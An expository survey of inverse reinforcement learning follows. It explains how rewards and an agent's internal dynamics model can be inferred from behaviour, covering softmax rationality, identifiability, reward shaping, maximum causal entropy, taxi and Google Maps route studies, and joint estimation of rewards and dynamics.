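# Inferring an agent's internal model of the world from its behaviour: what inverse reinforcement learning and related methods recover and what they assume

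## Inferring an agent's model of the world from its choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of using a record of an agent's behaviour to work out what it wants. The agent may be a commuter, a laboratory animal or a computer program. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000. Economists had studied a very similar problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows how close the mathematics of the two fields has become. The usual output is a reward function, which gives a number for how much the agent values each state and each action.

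An agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its wants. Someone who drives home by the slow road may like the view or may believe that the motorway is closed, and the observer (the person or program that sees the behaviour and draws the inference) sees the same turn either way. A smaller group of researchers therefore tries to infer the agent's internal dynamics model, meaning the probabilities the agent assigns to each action leading from one state to the next.

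Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer users' beliefs about how a system works in order to help people who misunderstand its controls. Such a user's actions look poor under the real physics but may be close to ideal under the physics the user has in mind. A helper who mistakes the user's errors for preferences will help her get somewhere she never wanted to go. Economists have a different reason to infer beliefs. They want to forecast what people will do after a tax or a rule changes, and the forecast depends on whether the old behaviour came from tastes or from expectations.

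In all of this work, a recovered model can predict an agent's choices very well without being the model the agent uses, and several incompatible models can predict the same choices equally well.

### States, actions and the value of a choice

The standard description of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, a framework that goes back to Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard around 1960. It has five parts:

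- states, written s: the situations the agent can be in
- actions, written a: what it can do there
- the true dynamics, T(s′ | s, a): the probability that action a in state s really leads to state s′
- the reward function, r(s, a): how much the agent values taking action a in state s
- the discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1: how much a reward loses for each step it lies in the future

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent tries to maximize the average value of the discounted total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

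A policy, π(a | s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. An observer can estimate it by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, and can estimate the true dynamics, at least for the actions the agent tries, by counting where those actions lead. The observer can't estimate the agent's rewards or discount factor by counting.

A walker at a fork by a stream can take a bridge or try the stepping stones. The bridge leads home and has value 0. The stones may bring her to a hut that is worth R to her, and she believes they will do so with probability p. If they fail, she wades back to the path no better or worse off, so failure also has value 0. The stones therefore have an expected value of pR, and a perfect maximiser always takes them if pR is above 0.

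An optimal agent in a Markov decision process always takes the same action in a given state, unless several actions are equally good. Real walkers vary, and a model is refuted if a walker does something to which it gave zero probability. So nearly everyone in the field models the choice as partly random.

### Softmax rationality and the soft Bellman equation

The favourite way of doing so is softmax rationality: the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there, and τ for the temperature. Then

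π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the agent in state s. Only differences in value matter. If one of two actions is better by 1, the agent takes it 73.1% of the time at temperature 1, 88.1% at temperature 0.5 and 55.0% at temperature 5. As τ falls towards 0 the agent becomes the perfect maximiser again; as τ grows the choice approaches a coin toss.

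The values themselves come from the soft Bellman equation. Its two lines refer to each other:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ B(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The first line defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states s′. The second line gives V(s), the value of being in state s. An ordinary Bellman equation would use the value of the best action there, and the log of summed exponentials is a smoothed version of that maximum. To solve the pair, one starts from any guess at V and applies the two lines repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so there is exactly one solution.

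B is the internal dynamics model. It appears where textbooks usually write the true dynamics T, because an agent can only plan with the probabilities it believes.

Rawat and Rust give two derivations of the exponentials in the softmax formula. Economists assume that the agent always picks the best action, but that each action's reward includes a random extra which the agent sees and the observer does not. If those extras follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel, or type 1 extreme value, distribution), the agent's choices follow the softmax formula from the observer's point of view. Machine learning researchers instead assume that the agent gets a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping its choices spread out. Both approaches give the same value in the walker example. With pR = 1 and τ = 1, her soft value at the fork is log(e¹ + e⁰), or about 1.31. This is the 0.73 she collects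 on average from the stones plus an entropy term of 0.58. An economist would describe the 0.58 as her average gain from day-to-day reasons that only she can see.

Another version treats the randomness as error. The agent works out its values with the ordinary Bellman equation, as if it would act perfectly from then on, but makes errors when choosing. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish this model ("Boltzmann rationality") from the soft-Bellman one ("maximal causal entropy"), though other authors use the names loosely. The two models coincide for a single choice such as the walker's, but they can differ over many steps because the soft value of a later state also counts how much choice the agent has there.

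The notation also varies. Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, although they multiply by it rather than divide. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses η for the inverse temperature, and economists use β for the discount factor. Reddy and colleagues have no temperature in their equations, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. This doesn't matter as long as the scale of the reward is free, because doubling both the temperature and every reward leaves the policy unchanged. But if the rewards are fixed at particular numbers, a temperature of 1 is a substantive assumption about how noisy the agent is.

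### What the observer may not know

An observer might have to infer at least four things behind a policy, including the reward function, the internal dynamics model and the belief state, which is the agent's probability distribution over states it cannot see directly. The belief state is easy to confuse with the internal model. A walker in fog who is unsure which stream she has reached has an uncertain belief state, while a walker who thinks wet stones are safe has a mistaken internal model. The foraging agents in *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) can have both problems, because they see only part of their situation and may also be wrong about its rules.

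The remaining unknown is the planner, the procedure that turns a reward function and a model of the dynamics into a policy. Softmax choice based on the soft Bellman equation is one example; habit and planning only two steps ahead are others. Observers nearly always assume a particular planner, because the problem becomes far harder if the planner is also unknown.

Skalse and Abate combine the planner, the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature into a single function from rewards to policies, which they call the behavioural model. The observer's model is misspecified if it differs from the function that produced the behaviour. The function includes the dynamics, so the observer's model is misspecified if the agent has false beliefs about them and the observer assumes those beliefs are true. Their analysis suggests that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors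 in the inferred reward.

A confusion runs through much of this literature, and it concerns the phrase "unknown dynamics". It can mean that the observer does not know how the environment works. It can also mean that the agent has the environment wrong. These are different problems, and the probability of a recorded run shows where they separate. Leaving aside the starting state, that probability is a product over time steps t:

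π(aₜ | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The true dynamics T determine where the agent lands, whatever it expected. The internal model B enters this product only through the Q-values in π. So an observer learns about T by seeing where actions led, and about B only by seeing which actions the agent chose. If the walker slips on the stones four times in ten, that is evidence of how slippery they are, but only her willingness to try them is evidence of how slippery she expected them to be.

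Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, write the product with separate parameters in the two places and list three things to determine: the agent's reward function, the agent's belief about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. Their introduction, however, mostly motivates the method by the observer's ignorance of the dynamics. Demonstrations cover only the states an expert visits, and they hope to infer the unobserved transitions by finding which ones would make the expert's choices sensible. This recovers the real dynamics only if the expert's beliefs about them are right; otherwise, the observer fills the gaps with the expert's mistakes.

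Other formulations leave less room for a difference between the expert's model and the true dynamics. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the observer knows everything about the decision process except the reward "and, possibly, the transition function", while the expert acts on the optimal Q-values, so only the observer may be ignorant of the dynamics. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explicitly separates the expert's model from the true dynamics. It contrasts a procedure that fits the dynamics to recorded transitions and then holds them fixed while inferring the reward with one that jointly estimates the reward and the expert's subjective model of the dynamics.

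Using the same transition probabilities for where the agent lands and for where it expects to land assumes rational expectations, meaning that the agent's internal dynamics model equals the true dynamics. This assumption is often unstated. Rawat and Rust point out that it is also present in methods that work directly from recorded moves without specifying transition probabilities, because these methods use moves from the real environment to stand in for what the agent expected.

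### Counting the unknowns

Suppose a problem has 3 states and 2 actions, and the observer has watched long enough to know the policy exactly. The policy consists of 3 free numbers, one for each state, because the probabilities of the two actions in a state sum to 1.

The unknowns include 6 rewards, one for each pair of state and action. Each pair also has 3 transition probabilities, which must sum to 1, so 2 are free, making 12 across the 6 pairs. The discount factor brings the total to 19 unknowns, against 3 known numbers. The temperature would be a further unknown. Rawat and Rust's general formula also gives far more unknowns than known numbers, 22 in this case. That total fits a count of 3 rewards, as if one action per state served as a zero point, plus the discount factor and all 18 transition probabilities without the sum-to-1 rule.

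The 3 numbers fix something quite specific. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / τ

so the policy reveals, for each state, the difference in value between the two actions, in units of the temperature. Everything else has to come from assumptions or from other data. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, under the stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. More of the same data cures noise, but it does nothing for a quantity that is not identified.

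Knowing the dynamics and the discount factor does not rescue the reward: 6 unknowns remain against 3 numbers, and whole families of reshaped rewards lead to the same policy. The count for the opposite strategy is less often spelled out. Suppose the observer knows all 6 rewards and wants the internal dynamics model. That leaves 12 unknowns against 3 numbers, which is worse. Anyone who infers beliefs from a known reward therefore needs something more, such as a formula for the dynamics with few free parameters, or the same agent at several tasks with different known rewards. Each extra task adds 3 numbers, so four tasks would bring the count level, if the agent carries one internal model through all of them. (Level is necessary here and by no means sufficient. The new numbers may repeat what the old ones had already fixed.)

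Hardly anyone tries to infer an agent's whole mental state at once. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a theoretical paper on when one may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system, reviews inverse reinforcement learning and finds that solutions generally take information about the environment as given. It finds none that infers the whole mental state from the agent's policy alone, and suggests that a practical algorithm for this would probably be computationally infeasible. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour also only partly determines a broader kind of world model, one that covers causal relations among the environment's variables as well as the assignment of reward.

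### The walker's trade-off

The walker's problem leaves out nearly all of these unknowns. The story fixes the value of the bridge and the value of a failed crossing, and she has only one choice to make. Her behaviour still does not identify either of the two unknowns that remain, which are p, her believed chance of reaching the hut, and R, the hut's worth to her.

At temperature 1 she takes the stones with probability

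exp(pR) / (exp(pR) + exp(0)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−pR))

Suppose the observer finds that she takes the stones 73.1% of the time. Solving for the exponent gives pR = 1, and the observer learns only this product. She may believe she has a 0.5 chance of getting across and value the hut at 2, or believe she has a 0.1 chance and value it at 10. Both explanations fit perfectly, although in the second she expects to fall in and wants to reach the hut much more. A hundred crossings would leave the observed rate uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. A million crossings would remove nearly all of that uncertainty but would not help the observer choose between the two explanations.

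The observer can determine both p and R by making an outside assumption about one of them. For example, if the hut is worth 2 to the agent, p must be 0.5.

Observers who don't know p usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Suppose the stones actually hold 80% of the time. The observer then sets p to 0.8 and concludes that R = 1.25. If the walker believes p is 0.5, the hut is worth 2 to her, and the observer has understated its value by more than a third, mistaking her caution about the stones for a lack of interest in the hut. The error doesn't show in the fit, because 0.8 × 1.25 and 0.5 × 2 both equal 1. Reddy and colleagues report that, more generally, standard inverse reinforcement learning learns wrong rewards when users have a wrong internal model. Wei and colleagues find that, without a prior that ties the agent's model to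 the recorded transitions, one cannot distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics.

If the temperature τ is also unknown, knowing R is not enough to recover the walker's belief p. The exponent becomes pR/τ, and a rate of 73.1% implies only that this ratio is 1. If the hut is worth 2, she may believe p is 0.5 and choose with temperature 1, or she may believe the true value of 0.8 and choose more noisily, with temperature 1.6.

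All these readings fit the crossings that the observer has seen, but they lead to different predictions about what she would do if something changed. For example, somebody might add a prize to the hut that is worth exactly 1 to her, or convince her that the stones hold 80% of the time.

| Believed p | Worth R | Temperature τ | Takes stones now | With the prize added | Once she believes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
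| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73.1% | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 73.1% | 75.0% | nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 | 73.1% | 85.8% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 73.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |

The prize separates three of the four rows but not the top row from the bottom one, because changing R by a known amount reveals only the ratio p/τ. To find τ itself, the observer needs a choice that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, such as one between nothing and a guaranteed prize worth 2. The agent would take that prize 88.1% of the time at temperature 1 and 77.7% at temperature 1.6. Together, the two experiments can distinguish all four rows, which observing more crossings could not do.

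### Four questions for any recovered model

The observer may have recovered a full set of transition probabilities, a single parameter of them such as p, or only a product such as pR that has been given a name implying more.

A recovered belief is only as reliable as the least secure assumption behind it. To interpret the walker's crossing rate, the observer had to assume a planner, a temperature and two zero values, and then either R or p. In larger problems the observer must also assume some form for the dynamics and a reward class, which is the set of reward functions the method allows (weighted sums of a few given features, for instance).

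Records of ordinary behaviour are easy to collect but are the weakest kind of evidence. Some methods need observations of the same agent doing several tasks. Others also need the observer to arrange the environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for example, the experimenter can choose a series of environments, such as mazes with movable walls, and watch the agent in each. This is easy with a program, sometimes possible with a laboratory animal, and mostly impractical with taxi drivers.

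Researchers most often test these methods on simulated agents. They write an agent's internal model, generate behaviour from it, and check whether the method recovers the model. This shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, because the researchers built the agent to satisfy them. Predicting new choices by real agents is a better test of the assumptions, but all four rows of the walker's table would get the same score as long as conditions don't change. Evidence that the agent actually uses the recovered model has to come from its behaviour after a change for which the rival models make different predictions, or from a measurement of the belief that doesn't rely on the agent's choices.

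## Recovering the reward when the dynamics are taken as known

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the standard way to infer a reward under rational expectations, where the true dynamics T are used in place of the agent's beliefs. A group at Carnegie Mellon University developed it between 2008 and 2010, starting from the question of how taxi drivers choose their routes.

### Matching averages

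The method describes each state and action with a list of features f(s, a), such as the miles of motorway on a stretch of road or whether a turn is a left turn. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, θ·f(s, a), so the observer only has to find the weights θ. To do so, the observer adds up the features along each recorded run and averages the totals over all runs. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed matching these average totals in 2004, because any policy that matches the agent's also earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are.

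But many policies have the same totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) selects the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its probability as widely as the totals allow. On a road network, where a turn always leads to the same street, this makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

When outcomes depend on chance, an agent can't base its actions on outcomes it hasn't seen yet. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore switched to causal entropy, which measures how uncertain each action is given only what the agent has seen so far. The 2010 formula averages future values, whereas the 2008 formula averages their exponentials. The 2008 paper offered its formula as an approximation for settings where chance has little effect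 on behaviour. Suppose one action leads to a value of 10 or 0 with equal probability and another leads to a certain 6. The 2010 formula gives the gamble a value of 5 and predicts that the agent takes it 26.9% of the time, while the 2008 formula gives it a value of about 9.3 and predicts 96.5%. Rawat and Rust call this effect of the 2008 formula a risk-seeking bias.

The 2010 paper also proves that the maximum causal entropy policy minimizes the worst-case log loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what happened) when predicting actions from what the agent has seen so far. The worst case is taken over all agents with the observed feature totals. This guarantee covers the predicted actions but not the weights.

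### The backward pass, the forward pass and the gradient

The computation starts from a guess at the weights and repeats three steps.

1. **Backward pass.** At the last time step, N, the value of an action is just its reward, θ·f(s, a). From there the observer works backwards with V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a) and Q_t(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′). The policy at each step is π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)).
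2. **Forward pass.** The observer starts from the known distribution of first states and follows this policy through the dynamics. If D_t(s, a) is the probability of being in s and taking a at time t, then D_{t+1}(s′, a′) = π_{t+1}(a′ | s′) Σ_{s,a} D_t(s, a) T(s′ | s, a). Multiplying each D by the features and summing gives the expected feature totals.
3. **Gradient.** The observer subtracts the expected totals from the observed totals and moves the weights a little way in that direction.

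Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on 80% of mornings and a back road on the rest, and "motorway" is the only feature. With a weight of 0, the model predicts motorway use on 50% of mornings, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the weight increases. At a weight of 1.39, the model predicts 80%, the gradient is 0, and the procedure stops. Because the optimisation problem is convex, standard gradient methods reach the maximum likelihood weights.

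The backward pass is the soft Bellman equation with a temperature of 1, no discounting, and T in place of the internal model B. The forward pass also uses T, to determine where the agent lands. For an agent with false beliefs, the backward pass would need B and the forward pass would need T, but the standard method uses T in both.

### The same model in economics

John Rust's 1987 dynamic discrete choice model leads to almost the same calculation. Rawat and Rust call the two nearly isomorphic under three assumptions about the part of the reward that only the agent sees: it is added to the visible part, it is independent across periods given the state, and it follows the Gumbel distribution. Choosing reward weights to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions again gives a gradient equal to the observed feature totals minus the expected ones.

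Rust's nested fixed point algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation again for every trial set of parameters, as the backward pass does. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced a faster but less precise method that estimates the choice probabilities from the data first, then uses them to compute long-run feature totals only once.

Rawat and Rust use Denmark to illustrate the policy forecasts that economists want. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied little, so there is little data from which to estimate the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute what would happen under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

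### Pittsburgh taxis and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 version on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS logs covered more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. The model treated over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. The researchers cut the logs into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips to learn one set of weights for all the drivers, on 22 features describing road type, speed, lanes and turns. They kept 7,403 trips for testing, and the model had to predict each trip's route from its start and destination.

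On average, its most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took. Rawat and Rust describe this result as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly, which is too generous because the prediction matched at least 90% of the distance on only 52.98% of trips. Choosing the fastest route by road speed scored 72.38% and 43.12% on the same two measures, so the learned weights helped, but much of the success came from taxi drivers' preference for fast routes.

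The comparison also included a model that applies softmax choice separately at each junction, based on the total reward of the best route onwards. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them separate only at a later junction, this model gives those two a probability of 25% each and the other route 50%. The maximum entropy model gives each a third. On the taxi data, the junction model did nearly as well at matching distance (77.30%), but the maximum entropy model gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability on geometric average.

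*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used 110 million training routes, 10 million validation routes and a road graph of 200 million states. The final model predicted the exact route on 49.6% of driving trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for the baseline, which was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. The reported relative improvement was 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test only in a smaller set of cities.

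The final model uses a hybrid planner, which applies soft values for the first H steps and then assumes the driver takes the best route from there. An unlimited H gives the maximum entropy model and an H of 1 gives the junction-by-junction model. Barnes and colleagues found that an H of 10 was the most accurate, and suggest that people may weigh up all the routes within some horizon and approximate beyond it. The evidence for this is thin, since the hybrid beat the next-best method by only 0.23 percentage points for driving (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). The reward class mattered far more. In nine test cities, with the hybrid planner throughout, driving accuracy rose from 45.5% with a linear reward to 50.3% with a neural network plus a separate reward for every link in the road graph.

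Drivers can be assumed to know where a left turn leads, but they also have beliefs about delays, which may be wrong. Both models put travel costs into the reward, and the Google model uses the company's estimates of travel times from past traffic. A driver who wrongly expects a bridge to be jammed will therefore look like one who dislikes the bridge. Another difficulty is that the Google data came from phones in active navigation mode, so some drivers were presumably following Google's suggestions.

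### Rewards that fit equally well

Both studies tested their predictions on the road networks that supplied the training trips. Rewards that agree there can disagree elsewhere. Let h be any function that gives a number to each state, and define a new reward

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Under r_h, the value of every action in state s changes by the same amount, −h(s), so the softmax policy does not change. Andrew Ng and colleagues called this potential-based reward shaping in 1999, and h is the potential. In the earlier count for 3 states and 2 actions, h accounts for the 3 numbers that the policy does not determine. When the dynamics, discount factor and temperature are known, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping.

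A short list of features can greatly shrink this set, because most potentials would produce rewards that the features can't express. The reward the observer finds then depends on the choice of features.

A reward that fits the behaviour perfectly may still not be the agent's own, as one member of the set shows. If h is the agent's value function V, the new reward is Q(s, a) − V(s), which equals log π(a | s) at temperature 1. An observer can therefore reproduce the behaviour perfectly by using the logarithm of how often the agent chooses each action in each state as the reward. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator.

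Suppose a driver at a junction can turn left to a beach or right to a quarry. The beach is worth 2 to her, the quarry and the turns are worth 0, the trip ends at either place, and there is no discounting. She turns left 88.1% of the time. The table shows her true reward, a shaped version with a potential of 1 at the beach, and the log-policy reward. The last column gives the prediction from each reward if the junction is rebuilt so that the two destinations are swapped, and she knows this.

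| Reward | Left turn | Right turn | Beach | Quarry | Turns left now | Turns left after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Shaped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Log policy | −0.13 | −2.13 | 0 | 0 | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Shaping has replaced her liking for the beach with a liking for turning left. We could not detect this from any number of trips through the old junction, because turning left there always led to the beach.

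### Three ways to narrow the set

Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action. Writing a° for the anchor, the softmax formula gives

V(s) = r(s, a°) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a°) V(s′) − log π(a° | s)

This is one linear equation per state, and when γ is below 1 the equations have a single solution for V. The other rewards follow from r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

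Setting an anchor to zero is a substantive claim, and it has to be true. The driver has only one available action at the beach and at the quarry, so anchoring those states means asserting what the two places are worth to her. An observer who sets both places and the right turn to 0 will find that a left turn is worth 2. These rewards fit her behaviour perfectly but wrongly predict that she will keep turning left after the swap. Rawat and Rust describe a better case, a study of serial fiction by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which the anchor is quitting. It is reasonable to suppose that someone who stops reading a series gets nothing more from it.

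Observing the agent in a second environment can replace the anchors. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that behaviour in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. In the driver's case, the left turn's own advantage plus the beach's advantage over the quarry comes to 2 before the swap. After the swap, the left turn's advantage minus the beach's comes to −2. So the left turn has no advantage of its own, and the beach is worth 2 more than the quarry. This conclusion assumes that her tastes stayed the same and that she knew where the exits led both times.

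Machine learning researchers more often restrict the reward class. In adversarial methods, one neural network (the discriminator) learns to tell the expert's behaviour from a learner's, while the learner tries to produce behaviour that it can't tell apart. In the earliest version, generative adversarial imitation learning, the signal that trains the learner depends on the dynamics of the training environment. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to get a reward that would work elsewhere. They gave the discriminator a score with a built-in shaping term:

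f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

g is meant to learn the reward, while h absorbs whatever depends on the dynamics. Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and g takes only the state as input. To demonstrate this, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy from the earlier method failed completely, but an agent trained on the recovered reward learned to crawl.

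In the driver's case, the state-only rule eliminates the second and third rows of the table, because both turns happen in the same state and must therefore have the same reward. If she really did dislike right turns, the rule would also eliminate the correct reward. Rawat and Rust point out that economic rewards nearly always depend on the action, and that a change in g can then be offset by a change in h again. Lee and colleagues still use the adversarial method on their readers, with the value of quitting to fix g and h.

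### Keeping the whole set

If none of these assumptions is credible, the observer can work with every compatible reward at once. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers which policy to use in a new environment when only the old demonstrations are available. It groups existing methods by how they handle risk. "Best-case" methods pick any compatible reward and rely on it being the right one. "Worst-case" methods minimise the largest possible loss over the set of compatible rewards, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. "On-average" methods weight the rewards by a prior.

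Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious prior, which treats every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some policies over others. They construct priors without this bias and derive a formula for the centroid (average) of a bounded part of the compatible set. Planning with the centroid minimises the average loss. For instance, averaging the first and last rows of the driver's table gives a reward that predicts a 50% chance of a left turn after the swap. This average is a sensible hedge, but it doesn't recover the driver's actual reward, since the driver would turn left 11.9% of the time.

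In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) also argues for sets of utility functions rather than single estimates, using an older test from consumer economics for whether any utility function fits the data.

Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that certain counterfactuals have a definite answer even when behaviour does not determine a unique reward. For example, if a toll at the driver's old junction reduces the reward of a left turn by exactly 1 and the roads stay as they are, all three rows of the table predict that she turns left 73.1% of the time. The predictions from the compatible rewards differ only when the dynamics change.

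### When the agent's model is wrong

Suppose the driver hasn't noticed that the junction has changed. She still turns left 88.1% of the time, but now arrives at the quarry. An observer who assumes that she knows the roads and cares only about places will conclude that the quarry is worth 2 more to her than the beach. An observer who compares her behaviour before and after the swap will conclude that she enjoys left turns and doesn't care where she ends up. An observer who fixes the rewards for the right turn and both places at their true values will conclude that she gets a reward of 4 from turning left. All three conclusions fit the data perfectly, but they are wrong because they assume she knows where each turn leads.

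The error has a general form. If the agent plans with an internal model B while the observer assumes T, then one reward that the observer will find compatible with the behaviour is

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ [B(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

where V is the value function under the agent's own beliefs. Substituting r̂ into the soft Bellman equation with T gives back the agent's actual policy. Her overoptimism about an action shows up as a liking for it. If she overestimates by 0.1 her chance of reaching a state worth 10 more than the alternative, the action seems to carry an extra reward of about 1.

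Skalse and Abate's finding that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors follows a similar logic. Adding a shaping term calculated with the agent's own model, γ Σ_s′ B(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s), to her true reward leaves her behaviour unchanged for every h. Under the true dynamics, however, this term equals ordinary shaping plus a remainder of γ Σ_s′ [B(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)] h(s′). However small the difference between B and T, a large enough h makes this remainder bigger than the original reward. Two agents with the same small misconception can thus behave identically while wanting quite different things, and no method could distinguish them by their behaviour in that environment.

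A wrong discount factor causes the same kind of error. If the observer's γ is off by 0.01 and the potential differs by 1,000 between two states, the remainder differs by 10 between actions that lead to them. But these are worst cases that require rewards with huge components that cancel out in the agent's planning. If the values of different states are fairly close together, a small error in the dynamics adds only a small error to r̂.

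The Google Maps study includes real cases in which the drivers were right about the roads and the observer was wrong. Barnes and colleagues found them by looking for the largest link-specific rewards in each region. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for driving through it. In Spokane, the map marked a segment as drivable although flexible posts stood across it, and the model learned a large negative reward there. Some of the strongest preferences in the model were therefore corrections for errors in the map. These corrections improve the route planner, but they are not evidence that drivers like or dislike those roads.

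## Estimating reward and dynamics together

An observer without a reliable model of the dynamics has to learn them as well as the reward. An expert's demonstrations leave gaps in what the observer can learn about the dynamics, because they don't cover states she never visits. Herman and colleagues try to fill these gaps by estimating the reward and the dynamics at the same time, a method they call Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics (SERD).

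### Scoring actions and outcomes

SERD has three sets of parameters: θ_R for the reward, θ_B for the agent's internal dynamics model and θ_T for the true dynamics. Apart from a term for the starting states, the log-likelihood of the recorded runs is

L = Σ [log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ_R, θ_B) + log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; θ_T)]

where the sum runs over every step of every run. The first term scores the agent's actions, using the softmax policy at temperature 1 that follows from the reward and the internal model. The second term scores where those actions led.

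If the three sets of parameters are separate, the two terms of this sum can be fitted independently, and the recorded transitions provide no information about θ_R and θ_B. But if the observer assumes that θ_B equals θ_T, both terms depend on the same dynamics, and the agent's choices become evidence about the real environment.

Suppose a traveller can cross a forest or take a road around it. We know from her other choices that she values getting across at 10, getting stuck at 0 and taking the road at 6. She takes the road on 95.3% of trips, so by the softmax formula, trying the forest is worth 3 less to her than taking the road. Its value is therefore 3, which implies a 0.3 chance of getting across. With a hundred trips, we could estimate that chance from her choices with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Counting the outcomes of her forest crossings would give a standard error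 of about 21 points, because she would try the forest only about five times.

This works only if she doesn't particularly dislike forests and is right about her chances. If she is wrong, 0.3 is an estimate of her belief and may be far from her actual chances.

The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the dynamics from the recorded transitions, solves the soft Bellman equation, and moves all the parameters a little in the direction that raises L. For a parameter θ of the internal model, it needs to know how much each Q-value would change:

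∂Q(s, a)/∂θ = γ Σ_s′ [∂B(s′ | s, a)/∂θ] V(s′) + γ Σ_s′ B(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′)/∂θ

The first term is the gain from shifting probability towards better next states. The second passes gains in later states back to earlier ones, so a choice made on open ground can change the estimate for a forest several steps away. Herman and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to a single gradient. But the likelihood may have more than one peak, so different starting points may lead to different answers.

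### An expert who knows the terrain

To test SERD, Herman and colleagues divided a satellite image into a grid of open ground and forest. A simulated traveller could move in four directions or stay put. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise took her to one side. In the forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3 and otherwise took her to one of the other reachable cells at random, with her current cell counted among them. Her reward had two features, the brightness of the image (which favoured roads) and whether she was at the goal, each with a weight of 6. The discount factor was 0.99.

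The observer knew the features and which cells were forest, but had to estimate two reward weights and nine transition models. There was one transition model for each direction in each terrain, and one for staying put. Each had five possible outcomes, so the transition models had 45 parameters in total.

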